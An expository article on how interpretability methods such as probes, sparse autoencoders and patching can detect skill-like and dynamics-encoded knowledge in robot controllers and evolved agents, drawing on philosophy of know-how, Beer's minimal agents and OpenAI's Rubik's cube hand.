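# Detecting skill-like and dynamics-encoded knowledge in embodied learned agents

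## What skill-like knowledge is and how interpretability looks for knowledge

Interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers developed most of its methods on image classifiers and language models, where they usually ask whether a network holds a certain piece of information, for instance that a picture contains a dog. That question is harder to answer for networks that control robots and simulated animals. A robot may cross loose gravel without falling, but what it has learned may not correspond to any number that a researcher could identify inside its network.

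Knowledge is *skill-like* if it shows in doing something well under varying conditions, whether or not anyone can state it as facts. It is also *dynamics-encoded* if it lies in how the state of the agent, or of the agent and world together, changes over time, so that no single stored value contains it. An agent's *policy* is the learned function that turns its observations, and its memory if it has one, into actions. Policies range from evolved networks with a handful of units to vision-language-action models, which usually build on a pretrained vision-language model and map camera images and a written instruction to movements. It is an open question to what extent methods designed to find stored information can find skill-like knowledge, and what other methods could work where they fail.

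### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have argued about a related distinction since Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which held that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main arguments. One is a regress argument. If acting intelligently always required first considering a proposition, and considering a proposition can itself be done well or badly, then each act of considering would require an earlier one, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle also argued that knowing facts is not enough for skill, because no list of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard it.

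Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way in which one could swim oneself. An obvious objection is that a learner can know this fact and still be unable to swim. Her instructor might point at a swimmer and tell her, truthfully, that she could swim like that too. Defenders answer that she must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics object that this practical grasp is just know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea with a comparison to computer programs. On her account, to represent a task practically is to break it down into instructions that the system can already execute.

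In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington argue that knowing-that depends on knowing-how, rather than the reverse. Knowing that P is knowing how to represent P, ground that representation in the fact, guide action with it and store traces of it, together with the exercise of that know-how. The stored trace need not look like a sentence and can be a configuration of connection weights that brings the representation back under suitable conditions. They also adopt a criterion from Jerry Fodor (1968) that is more useful for machines than any analysis of the verb "to know": a system knows *that* those are the operations to perform if it computes by executing stored instructions, but only knows *how* if it performs them because of the way it is wired or has wired itself.

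A trained policy looks like a clear case of knowing how by Fodor's standard, since no processor fetches instructions from its weights. But Piccinini and Hetherington, writing about brains, insist that brains build internal models of their surroundings and act on them. A policy could likewise count as knowing how to get through a maze and still carry a readable map of it. Human skill can also depend on both kinds of knowledge. The amnesic patient HM could form no new memories of facts or events, but he still got better over ten trials at tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror. However, he could do the task only after someone reminded him what it was. The philosophical debate therefore suggests looking for both know-how and internal models in a policy, but it doesn't settle which of them is there.

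### A policy, its memory and its world

Most robot controllers act at regular time steps. At step $t$ the policy receives an observation $o(t)$, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles. If the policy is a recurrent network it also has a hidden state $h(t)$, a vector of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. Two functions define it:

$$h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)), \qquad a(t) = \pi(o(t), h(t)).$$

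Here $f$ updates the memory and $\pi$ produces the action. Training sets the weights in both functions, and they stay fixed afterward. The *activations*, the values that the network's units take on a given input, change from moment to moment. The hidden state is one set of activations. A policy without memory has only $\pi$, so its action depends only on the current observation.

The world has a state of its own, $w(t)$, which covers positions, speeds and whatever else matters to what happens next. It changes with the action, $w(t+1) = g(w(t), a(t))$, and it fixes what the agent observes, $o(t) = q(w(t))$. Substituting these into the policy's equations leaves a single rule for the joint state of world and memory:

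$$(w(t+1), h(t+1)) = F(w(t), h(t)).$$

In this closed loop, actions change the world, the world changes the observations, and the observations change the next actions. Apart from noise, $F$ needs no outside input. A fixed point of $F$ is a joint state that the loop maps to itself, such as a robot standing still. Nearby states may move towards it or away from it. A limit cycle is an isolated repeating path. When it is stable, nearby states return to it, as when a walking robot recovers its stride after a light shove. Fixed points and limit cycles of $F$ are properties of the whole loop, and the same network may not produce this behavior when it is disconnected from the robot's legs and given one constant observation.

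### Features, probes and interventions

A *feature* is an internal variable of a network that tracks some property, such as whether a gripper is closed. A feature seldom corresponds to a single unit. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has units, so each quantity spreads over several units and each unit mixes several quantities. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. If $x$ is the activation vector and $u$ is a feature's direction, the feature's strength is how far $x$ extends along $u$.

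The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that features are directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which all features that networks use are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and a small recurrent network encodes a symbol's position in a sequence in a form resembling the layers of an onion. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for language models built on the transformer, the dominant network design. The weak version survives, but Lee and colleagues point out that hardly any result could refute it, because a linear code for one feature in one layer of one model implies little about other features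 or models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims under one name. Researchers still use linear methods, which often work, but these methods can miss information that a network holds in a curved form.

A *linear probe* is the simplest such method. A researcher records activations, labels each with the property of interest, and fits $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$ to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on fresh recordings, the property is linearly accessible. Failure is weaker evidence because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information may be absent or the probe may just be too simple. A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong quantity to predict. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black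 and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers.

*Sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) do not need labels. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, set the method out for a robot policy. In slightly simplified notation:

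$$\alpha(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, u_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. Each $u_i$ has length one, and the dictionary has more directions than $x$ has coordinates. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x).$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes every active feature, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer of them active. Someone then has to name the features, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly. Ahmed and colleagues instead name features by a fixed rule and keep a name only if it also fits episodes that were not used to choose it.

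The resulting dictionary is not unique. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which separately trained SAEs differ in their individual features but match in the larger subspaces those features occupy. An important consequence of the equations for skills is that whatever is the same in every recorded activation goes into the constant $b_0$, where it is not penalized, and gets no feature of its own.

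Researchers use other methods to study how parts of a network work together. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that jointly carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is a group of components in a language model that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Researchers test what a part does by intervening on the network. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and check which behaviour transfers with them. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or hold a feature at a fixed value, while the model runs. Steering a robot changes its action and therefore what it observes next, which affects its later actions, so the effect can grow or die out.

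### Decoded, used, explained

These methods may show that a quantity can be decoded from the activations, that the policy uses it, or that it explains the skill. These claims differ in strength, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

Probes can often decode information at a layer where the network does not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately decoded the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar gap in a transformer that infers how expert its partner is. Probes decoded the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing this information had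 no effect there and only began to have one near layer 36.

One standard way to test whether a model uses a piece of information is to remove it. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as *amnesic probing*. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes it, the method removes every direction from which a linear probe can read the property, measures the change in behaviour, and compares it with the change after removing equally many random directions. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's accuracy is not correlated with how much the property matters to the task. SAE features need the same check, because neither good reconstruction nor an intelligible name guarantees that a feature has any effect (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026).

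Showing that a system uses a part does not explain what the part does. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain song region stops the bird singing at once, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect was weak evidence of what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when an earlier component of a language model is removed, later components partly compensate.

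One example of an informative intervention comes from mice that wait before making a movement. Activity on both sides of a motor area predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. So each side can hold the plan and restore the other, which recordings of undisturbed activity would not have revealed. Explanations of a robot's skill should meet at least as high a standard. They should identify which operation a part performs and predict how the robot will do when conditions change, including where it will fail.

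### A controller that pushes a mass

A small calculation shows how far apart these findings can lie. Take a controller that moves a block of mass $m$ along a frictionless rail to a target at position 0. It observes the block's position $x$ and speed $v$, has no memory, and applies the force

$$-kx - dv,$$

a pull towards the target plus a brake proportional to speed. Newton's law then gives $m\ddot{x} + d\dot{x} + kx = 0$. Trying solutions of the form $e^{rt}$ yields

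$$r = \frac{-d \pm \sqrt{d^2 - 4km}}{2m}.$$

If $d^2$ is smaller than $4km$, the block swings past the target and back, and if it is larger, the block approaches the target slowly. The block stops fastest without overshoot when $d = 2\sqrt{km}$.

Suppose the designers fix $k = 4$ and let training find $d$, always using a block of mass 4. Training arrives at $d = 2\sqrt{16} = 8$, which is ideal only for that mass, so in some sense the controller has learned the mass. With a block of mass 1, the controller brakes too hard, and the final approach takes nearly four times as long as it would with the ideal $d = 4$. With a block of mass 16 that starts from rest, it overshoots by 16 per cent of the starting distance.

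No probe can learn to read it. A probe learns from examples in which the label varies, and here every label is 4. One that always answers 4 scores perfectly and has read nothing. An SAE has nothing to separate out either. Swapping in other blocks after training does not help, because the activations depend only on $x$ and $v$ and are therefore identical for every mass at the same position and speed. (A careless test could suggest otherwise. Among blocks that start from rest, only those heavier than 4 overshoot, so an activation recorded beyond the target gives away a heavy block. The probe would then be reading where the block is, which the controller observes anyway.)

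Yet the mass is easy to recover. Measuring the force at two states gives $k$ and $d$, and the mass is then $d^2/(4k) = 64/16 = 4$. But this formula assumes an optimal controller. In general $m = d^2/(4k\zeta^2)$, where the damping ratio $\zeta$ is 1 for the fastest stop without overshoot. The same $k$ and $d$ also describe a sluggish controller for a mass of 1 ($\zeta = 2$) and a springy one for a mass of 16 ($\zeta = 0.5$). Nothing inside the network determines which interpretation is right, so researchers have to assume what the controller is for, as they do whenever they infer an agent's knowledge from its behaviour.

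Now let the block sometimes have mass 1 and sometimes mass 4, with no label to show which. The ideal brake is $d = 4$ for the light block and $d = 8$ for the heavy one. At $x = 0.5$ and $v = -1$, with the block on its way to the target, the light block needs a force of $-2 + 4 = 2$ and the heavy one $-2 + 8 = 6$. The observation is the same in both cases. Since $a(t) = \pi(o(t), h(t))$, the hidden state must differ. A controller that handles both blocks well has to carry something over from earlier steps, for instance how the block responded to the last push: a force of 2 accelerates the light block at 2 and the heavy one at 0.5. So some memory varies with the mass and a probe has something to find. (A controller that settles for a compromise such as $d = 6$ needs no memory, but it is also worse at the task.)

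The memory could just as well hold the brake coefficient $d$ as the mass. With only two blocks, a linear probe cannot tell these apart, because any quantity with two values is a linear function of any other. A third block of mass 9 would need $d = 12$. Masses of 1, 4 and 9 are not an exact linear function of coefficients of 4, 8 and 12, but a straight line fitted to the three points still accounts for 98 per cent of the variance. A good score on "mass" would therefore be weak evidence that the memory holds mass.

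Patching would show whether the controller uses the information the probe found. If we copy the hidden state from a heavy run into a light run at $x = 0.5$, $v = -1$, the force should jump from 2 to 6. Within a few steps, $f$ will have corrected the hidden state based on the light block's response, so someone who checked only the block's final position might conclude that the patch had no effect.

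### Four places where the knowledge can sit

The variants of the example put what the controller has learned in different places, and each calls for a different search.

With two blocks, the *internal state varies* with the current mass. Probes, SAEs and patching suit this case, which researchers hope to find when they train probes on a real robot's memory.

The *rule that updates the state* contains a more general relation between a block's mass and its response to a push. This relation governs how $h$ changes and is not contained in any single value of $h$, so finding it requires disturbing the memory or the observations and tracking how $h$ changes afterwards. If the rule works, the hidden state should settle in one region with the light block and in another with the heavy one, and should move between them after a swap. With its memory frozen, the controller could still handle the present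 block but not the next one. Hu and colleagues mention paths through state space as the likely mechanism for such recurrent computation, and they advise treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and dynamics as a hypothesis to test.

When there is only ever one block, its mass is encoded in *fixed weights*, as $d = 8$, rather than in activations. Training separate controllers on different masses can supply the variation needed to detect it. Controllers trained on masses of 1, 4 and 9 would end up with $d$ equal to 4, 8 and 12, so the mass would be perfectly readable from the weights across those networks. This requires retraining, which is trivial for one coefficient but very expensive for a large robot model.

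Finally, the knowledge can sit in the *loop through body and world*. If the block moves through a fluid, drag adds a braking force, $-cv$, and the outcome now depends on the sum $c + d$. If $c = 8$, a controller with no brake at all stops a mass of 4 perfectly, and inspecting the network cannot explain why. If $c = 3$, training yields $d = 5$, and the earlier formula gives a mass of $25/16$, about 1.6, instead of 4, unless the drag is added to $d$. Only an analysis of the joint state, or an experiment that changes the fluid, accounts for the drag correctly.

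The boundaries between these four places are not sharp. The update rule is itself made of fixed weights, and a real policy probably draws on all four at once. Separating them is still useful because finding no knowledge in one place does not rule it out in the others.

### Why an auditor cares

Someone approving a robot for work around people needs to know what it will do in untested conditions. A probe for mass finds nothing in the controller trained on a mass of 4, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that mass plays no part in the controller's behaviour. The first heavy load then overshoots. The auditor wants the policy's knowledge in a form that people can check. Users of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, disagreed about whether this is a reasonable thing to want.

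In *Challenge* (2021), Daniel Filan challenged readers to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best public program at the time was KataGo. Someone who succeeded could, among other things, predict without running the program how it responds to an opponent who copies its moves, and write a new program that plays just like it without copying its parameters. An earlier post on a university blog, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), held that the knowledge in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was entirely implicit and that people could access it only by playing against the program.

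Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the goal looked wildly unmanageable for some meanings of "know", such as if it required turning a human athlete's ingrained instincts into propositions. Filan replied that the knowledge should include those instincts, but that the propositions could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo said this sounded like a request to revive the old programme of building AI from explicit rules. Filan agreed that it would take a massive effort, and said he would be surprised if it took fewer than ten person-years.

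The mass controller meets Filan's demand with the single proposition that, at position $x$ and speed $v$, the controller pushes with $-4x - 8v$. This describes the instinct completely, and anyone who has it can work out the 16 per cent overshoot without running a test, but it does not include the mass. A complete restatement of a skill can therefore support every prediction an auditor wants and still leave out what the skill is fitted to.

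It is easy here only because the controller consists of two numbers. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that a program might contain far more rules of the form "in this situation, move here" than any person could consider, and that many of them would depend on the random numbers that training started from. Two equally strong programs would then often choose different moves, with no principle behind the difference. Filan said he would also be happy with an inexact description, so long as it captured the relevant details of how the program responds to specified strategies. That is much more realistic, though somebody then has to decide which details are relevant.

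Part of the disagreement was about the word "know". Ngo took knowing something to mean having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can fairly easily extract that thing. He would not say that a sorting algorithm knows how to sort, since one can just say that it sorts. The controller with $d = 8$ probably fails his definition too. But he was content to say that a trained Go network knows a lot about Go, much as a dog knows a lot about running, so he accepted that networks can have skill-like knowledge but doubted that it could be extracted as sentences.

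An auditor needs less than either of them was discussing. Another participant, Nisan, suggested a system that explains any move or position when asked, so that people don't have to hold all the knowledge at once. The questions for a robot would be narrower, such as whether and how it will behave differently if the load is heavier, the floor wetter or the camera ten centimetres lower. If the policy tracks the load in its memory, a probe followed by patching may be enough to answer the question about load. If the load never varied in training, the auditor has to work from the weights or change the load and watch what the robot does.

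## Small evolved agents that tell objects apart by moving

A controller that pushes a mass through a fluid can leave part of the braking to drag. A simulated agent that the cognitive scientist Randall Beer built in the 1990s depends on its surroundings much more. It uses only 14 artificial neurons to catch circles and avoid diamonds. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer worked out in detail how it does this, so the agent is the clearest available case of knowledge in the closed loop between an agent and its surroundings.

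### The agent and its task

The agent has a round body 30 units across and can only move left and right. Objects fall towards it one at a time at a constant speed, starting up to 50 units to either side. The circle is 30 units wide. The diamond is a square with 30-unit sides, standing on one corner, so it is about 42 units wide. Seven rays fan out from the agent over an angle of 30 degrees. Each ray excites its own sensory neuron when it hits an object, and closer objects excite it more strongly. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor outputs sets the agent's sideways speed.

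Leaving out a few constants, the state $s_i$ of each neuron follows

$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\, o_j + I_i,$$

where $o_j$ is the output of neuron $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of its connection to neuron $i$, and $I_i$ is the input from a ray, if the neuron has one. The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how slowly the neuron responds. If everything on the right except $s_i$ stayed constant, the neuron would cover about 63 per cent of the distance to its final value in a time $\tau_i$.

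An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths, time constants and other network parameters. It scored each agent on 24 drops, using only the final horizontal distance between agent and object, which had to be small for circles and large for diamonds. The score did not reward having a neuron that responds to circles. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that averaged above 90 per cent, and the best agent scored 97 per cent on 10,000 random drops. Some of its failures follow from symmetry alone. Its body and network are the same on the left and the right, so when a diamond starts exactly above it, nothing favours either side and it cannot dodge.

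### How scanning separates circles from diamonds

The agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but end with a large movement away if it is a diamond.

To explain this, Beer held an object still at one point in the agent's view, let the neurons settle, and noted the resulting sideways speed. Repeating this for every point gives a map of these speeds. In some regions the agent ends up moving to centre the object, and in others it moves away. In a region straight ahead it stops, because an object that covers the five central rays or all seven inhibits the interneurons more than it excites them.

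In a real trial the neurons never have time to settle, so the agent's movement lags behind the map. An object that appears to one side is in a centring region, and the agent moves towards it. When the object is straight ahead, the neurons are still active from a moment before, so the agent overshoots. The object is now in a centring region on the other side, so the agent turns back, and these repeated overshoots make up its scans. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants to stop the overshoot from building up, the agent became much worse at telling objects apart.

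The two shapes produce different maps because they differ in width. A wider object touches more rays at a given distance, so the regions of avoidance and stopping begin further from the agent. A circle drifts into the stopping region when the neurons have too little activity left to keep the agent moving, and the agent stays beneath it. A diamond meets the enlarged avoidance region earlier, at the second turn of the scan. The agent pauses there instead of turning back, moves further away, starts to return and then moves away permanently.

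Beer removed corners from the diamond to check that the agent was responding to its width. A single corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing at the agent made little difference. Across ellipses, wedges, lines and other shapes, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

The best evidence for this account is that it predicted strange mistakes. The agent tends to catch objects about 40 units wide, although it avoids slightly narrower and slightly wider ones. Beer traced this to timing, since an object of that width crosses the midline inside the stopping region one swing earlier than a circle does. If this is right, even wider diamonds should be caught at still earlier crossings. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found a second band of catches between widths of about 48 and 54, and a third beginning near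 59. Summarizing the agent's knowledge as "avoid wide things" would have missed all three bands.

The skill also depends on the object's fall. With the object held at a height of 75, the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond, as usual. At a height of 50, it avoided the circle and centred the diamond. This does no harm in normal trials, because by the time the object falls to that height, the agent has already centred the circle or moved away from the diamond. Beer concluded that the network by itself doesn't really "know" the difference between the shapes, and that the distinction arises only when network, body and falling object act together.

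Evolution changed only the network, so in one sense whatever the agent acquired must be in its parameters. But those parameters fit a particular body and speed of fall, just as the brake coefficient of 8 fitted a mass of 4, and they do not separate circles from diamonds without that body and speed.

### When the agent commits itself

If the agent classified the object first and then acted on the result, there should be a moment after which changing the object no longer affects the agent's behavior. Beer looked for this moment by replacing a circle with a diamond, or the reverse, at later and later times in the fall.

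Beer found no single moment at which the agent committed to catching or avoiding an object. When a circle became a diamond during the first approach, the agent responded to the diamond. During the first scan, it was largely committed to catching, though with lapses. In later scans, a switch could change the outcome again, except around each reversal of direction, and the agent was mostly committed for good only near the final reversal. The pattern was less regular for diamonds, but the agent was fairly committed to avoiding them by the time it paused. Beer's interpretation is that it makes little sense to say the agent decided before it had almost finished acting.

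The maps explain why commitment comes and goes. Switching the object replaces one map with the other, while the neurons and body continue from their current state. Whether the agent still ends up under the object depends on that state.

However, this test measures whether the outcome can still change, not whether the neurons carry information about the shape. Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors among the interneurons, and no evidence that any combination of them represented width. The same interneurons were active several times in both kinds of trial. A linear probe might still separate the two shapes. Late in a trial it would certainly do well, but only by detecting the result of the behaviour, because a caught circle fills the agent's view and an avoided diamond leaves it empty. A successful probe would be more interesting early in the fall, when the two shapes look almost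 the same through the agent's seven rays.

Interventions on the network were informative only when combined with the analysis of the agent's movement. Interneuron 9 drives the scans in one direction, and interneuron 12 cuts the last of these scans short by inhibiting interneuron 9. Beer correctly predicted that breaking this one connection just as a circle entered the stopping region would make the agent overshoot and avoid the circle. He argues that this result shows the connection's role in the dynamics, not that anything represents a circle, though a researcher who saw only the result might label the connection a circle detector.

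### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder had already made a more general case against representations in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example was the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. A spindle turns with the engine and carries two hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and close a valve, which reduces the steam and slows the engine. When the engine slows, the arms drop and open the valve.

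A computational device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Van Gelder argued that the governor contains no such steps. Arms and engine influence each other continuously and at the same time. If $\omega$ is the engine's speed and $\theta$ the angle of the arms from the vertical,

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}.$$

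The first term is the outward push from the rotation, the second is gravity on arms of length $l$, and the third is friction. The constant $n$ is the gear ratio between engine and spindle.

The obvious reply is that the angle represents the speed. William Bechtel, another philosopher, defended this view in 1998, pointing out that the valve uses the angle as a stand-in for the speed. Van Gelder had anticipated the reply and objected that angle and speed correspond only when the system is in equilibrium. Setting the acceleration and velocity of the arms to zero gives

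$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,n^2\omega^2},$$

so each speed has its own angle. Suppose the arms rest at 60 degrees and the engine suddenly runs 10 per cent faster. They will eventually settle at about 66 degrees, but at first they are still at 60, and anyone reading the speed from the angle would get the old value.

Van Gelder is right about the angle, but the speed is still recoverable. The first equation can be solved for $\omega$ while the arms are moving outward or inward, if one also knows their velocity and acceleration. A probe trained only on the angle would make errors during every disturbance, but giving it the motion of the arms could in principle eliminate them. Being able to recover the speed doesn't settle whether the governor represents it.

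The step from steam engines to minds is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody thought that keeping a wheel at constant speed required a mind that works like a computer. Wheeler accepts the dynamical view in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, but finds the most compelling reasons for it in research on autonomous agents that act in a world. Beer himself later stopped expecting the dynamical view to prevail quickly. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he holds that the idea of a dynamical system alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything.

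Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a different objection in *Doing Without Representing?* (1995). They argued that critics of representation had chosen problems that don't need it. The governor, for example, only has to respond to an engine that is present. Other problems are "representation-hungry", either because they concern things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or because they require the same response to situations that share no simple physical property.

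Their objection also applies to the circle-catching agent, since the object stays in view for most of the trial. Beer conceded some truth in this, but answered that the agent's response already depends on its internal state as well as on the object, and that internal state is all an agent needs to respond differently to the same scene. He also resisted calling every such state a representation. Physical systems in general have internal states, so if they all counted as representations, the claim that minds use representations would be almost empty.

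Beer's agent refutes the claim that sorting objects into categories requires an internal label for the category. In *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, Brancazio and Meyer (2023) see correcting such claims as a main use of small models. But one agent without labels doesn't show that other agents lack them, especially agents whose tasks require memory.

### Remembering an object that has gone

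Beer and Paul Williams therefore studied a task that depends on an object no longer present. The agent sees one object fall, then a second, and must catch or avoid the second depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the first. The second object alone does not determine the right response, so some trace of the first must remain after it is gone. Williams and Beer (2010) applied information theory to agents of this kind in *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents*, and in 2015 the two published a fuller analysis, *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*.

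The basic quantity is mutual information. Run the agent many times with first objects of different sizes $S$, and record some part of the system, $X_t$, at the same moment $t$ in every run. Then

$$I(S; X_t) = \sum_{s,x} p(s,x) \log_2 \frac{p(s,x)}{p(s)\,p(x)}$$

is the number of bits by which knowing $X_t$ reduces uncertainty about the size. It is zero if the two are independent. Unlike a linear probe, it also registers curved relations. Calculating it at every moment shows when information about each object arrives, how long it lasts and where it goes. $X_t$ can be a single neuron, the whole network or the position of the body.

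An agent can use its position as memory. In the circle-catching agent, sideways speed depends only on the difference between the motor outputs, so position is the sum of all past differences. If the outputs become equal, the agent stays where it is, even after every neuron has returned to rest.

Suppose an agent uses its position to remember the size of the first object. The object has one of four equally likely sizes, or 2 bits of information, and the agent moves 0, 5, 10 or 15 units to the right depending on the size. Its neurons then settle to the same resting state every time. During the gap before the second object, the neurons hold 0 bits about the first object's size and the position holds 2. A probe on the neurons during this gap would find no information about the size, and copying all their activations from one run into another would have no effect.

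The mistake could get worse when the second object arrives. If that object always drops from the same place, an agent that has moved further right sees it further to the left. The rays pass this offset to the neurons, and the probe begins to succeed. A researcher could easily conclude that the network had stored the size in a hidden form and just retrieved it, when the agent had read it off its own position. A researcher could test this by pushing the agent 5 units sideways during the gap. If the memory is in the agent's position, the agent should then treat the first object as if it had been a different size.

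Real agents may or may not work this way. In the 2015 experiment, the agent watched the first object passively and acted on the second. While the agent stays still, its position cannot depend on the first object's size, so its memory of that size must be in its neurons when the second object appears. Its position can depend on the first size only after it starts to move, and by then its position may also reflect the comparison between the two sizes.

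Beer points out that even in the circle-catching agent, different behaviours can pass through the same neural state, so predicting what happens next also requires knowing the state of the body and the environment. A probe on that neural state would give the same output for each of those behaviours, however much training data it had.

### Two descriptions of one agent

Beer and Williams also analysed the relational agent's dynamics. Early in the second object's fall, every trajectory heads towards the same attractor, a state that draws in nearby states. As the object gets closer, the single attractor is replaced by two. The trajectories separate into two bundles, one for catching the object and one for avoiding it.

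They concluded that this account and the informational one complement each other. The information measure is a property of the whole set of trajectories at a given time. The state carries information about size while the trajectories for different sizes lie apart, and loses it when they merge. If the trajectories form two perfectly tight bundles, the state can carry at most one bit, which is enough to distinguish "catch" from "avoid" but not to identify the exact size. Information theory describes what an observer could learn from the state at each moment, and the dynamics explain why the trajectories spread or merged. The choice van Gelder posed between the two kinds of explanation looks unnecessary for this agent.

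Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells predicted edible food, with the rule sometimes reversing during the agent's lifetime. The simplest successful network had three neurons. When the researchers sampled its state at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment, the states fell into distinct clusters. The transitions between clusters formed two cycles, one for each rule, and a bad outcome moved the agent from one cycle to the other. These clusters arose in a continuous network that nobody designed to have discrete states, and they are much closer to the kind of state a probe is meant to detect than anything in the circle-catching agent.

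### The limit of scale

These analyses depend on the systems being very small. The circle-catching agent and its object take only 16 equations to describe, 14 for the neurons and two for the object's height and horizontal offset. Even so, Beer could not visualise the full dynamics. His most useful plots showed the height, the offset and the output of one interneuron, so two of the three plotted variables were outside the network. He analysed only the best agent, and noted that nobody had compared many successful agents on this task, as he and his colleagues had done for evolved walkers.

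Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, judge that information theory has so far been more successful than dynamical analysis when applied to real systems with many variables. Their example is Puppy, a four-legged robot with four hip motors and sensors in its hips, knees and feet. They measured transfer entropy, which is roughly how well the present value of one signal predicts the future value of another. Under random commands, transfer entropy was highest from each motor to its own hip joint. The pattern changed when the robot used running gaits and when it was moved from plastic foil to foam or rubber.

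That is useful evidence that body and ground affect what the robot can sense, but it is much weaker than Beer's evidence. The measurements show which signals predict which others, but not why a gait recovers from a stumble or when it would fail. Beer could predict new mistakes because he had mapped the agent's response to an object at every height and offset. A robot that views a cluttered kitchen through a camera can't be mapped this way, because a short list of coordinates can't describe what it sees.

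## Probing the memory of a robot hand and a blind navigator

Beer could map his agent's responses because a few numbers described everything around it. With larger recurrent agents, researchers usually start by probing the memory instead. This worked well for two agents. The memory of a robot hand that handles a Rubik's cube contained information about the cube's size, and the memory of a simulated agent that navigates houses without seeing them contained enough information to draw rough floor plans.

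### The hand and its cube

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a single human-like robot hand. A standard program worked out the sequence of moves needed to solve the puzzle, and the policy learned to carry them out by turning the top face 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. With the best policy and a cube with built-in sensors, the real hand completed a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two of ten trials.

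OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation. Because no simulator matches a real cube exactly, OpenAI varied the physics from one episode to the next. It started with a single simulated world and widened the variation whenever the policy did well. By the end, the cube measured anything from 49 to 66 mm across and weighed from 36 to 158 g, and gravity ranged from about 60 to 140 per cent of its normal strength. The policy received none of these values. At each step, it got only noisy estimates of the positions of the fingertips and the cube, the cube's orientation, the angles of its faces, and the goal. It had to infer everything else from how the cube moved. It could store what it inferred in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries two vectors, a hidden state and a cell state, from step to step.

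To find out what the policy had inferred, Akkaya and colleagues added these two vectors and trained a small classifier on the sum. The classifier had one hidden layer of 64 units, so it could also detect nonlinear relations that a linear probe would miss. It predicted whether a parameter, such as cube size or gravity, was above or below average in a simulated world that it had not encountered in training. Its accuracy was little better than chance at the first time step, but within a few seconds it rose to more than 80 per cent for some parameters, including cube size. For the cube's mass, it was only 50 to 60 per cent.

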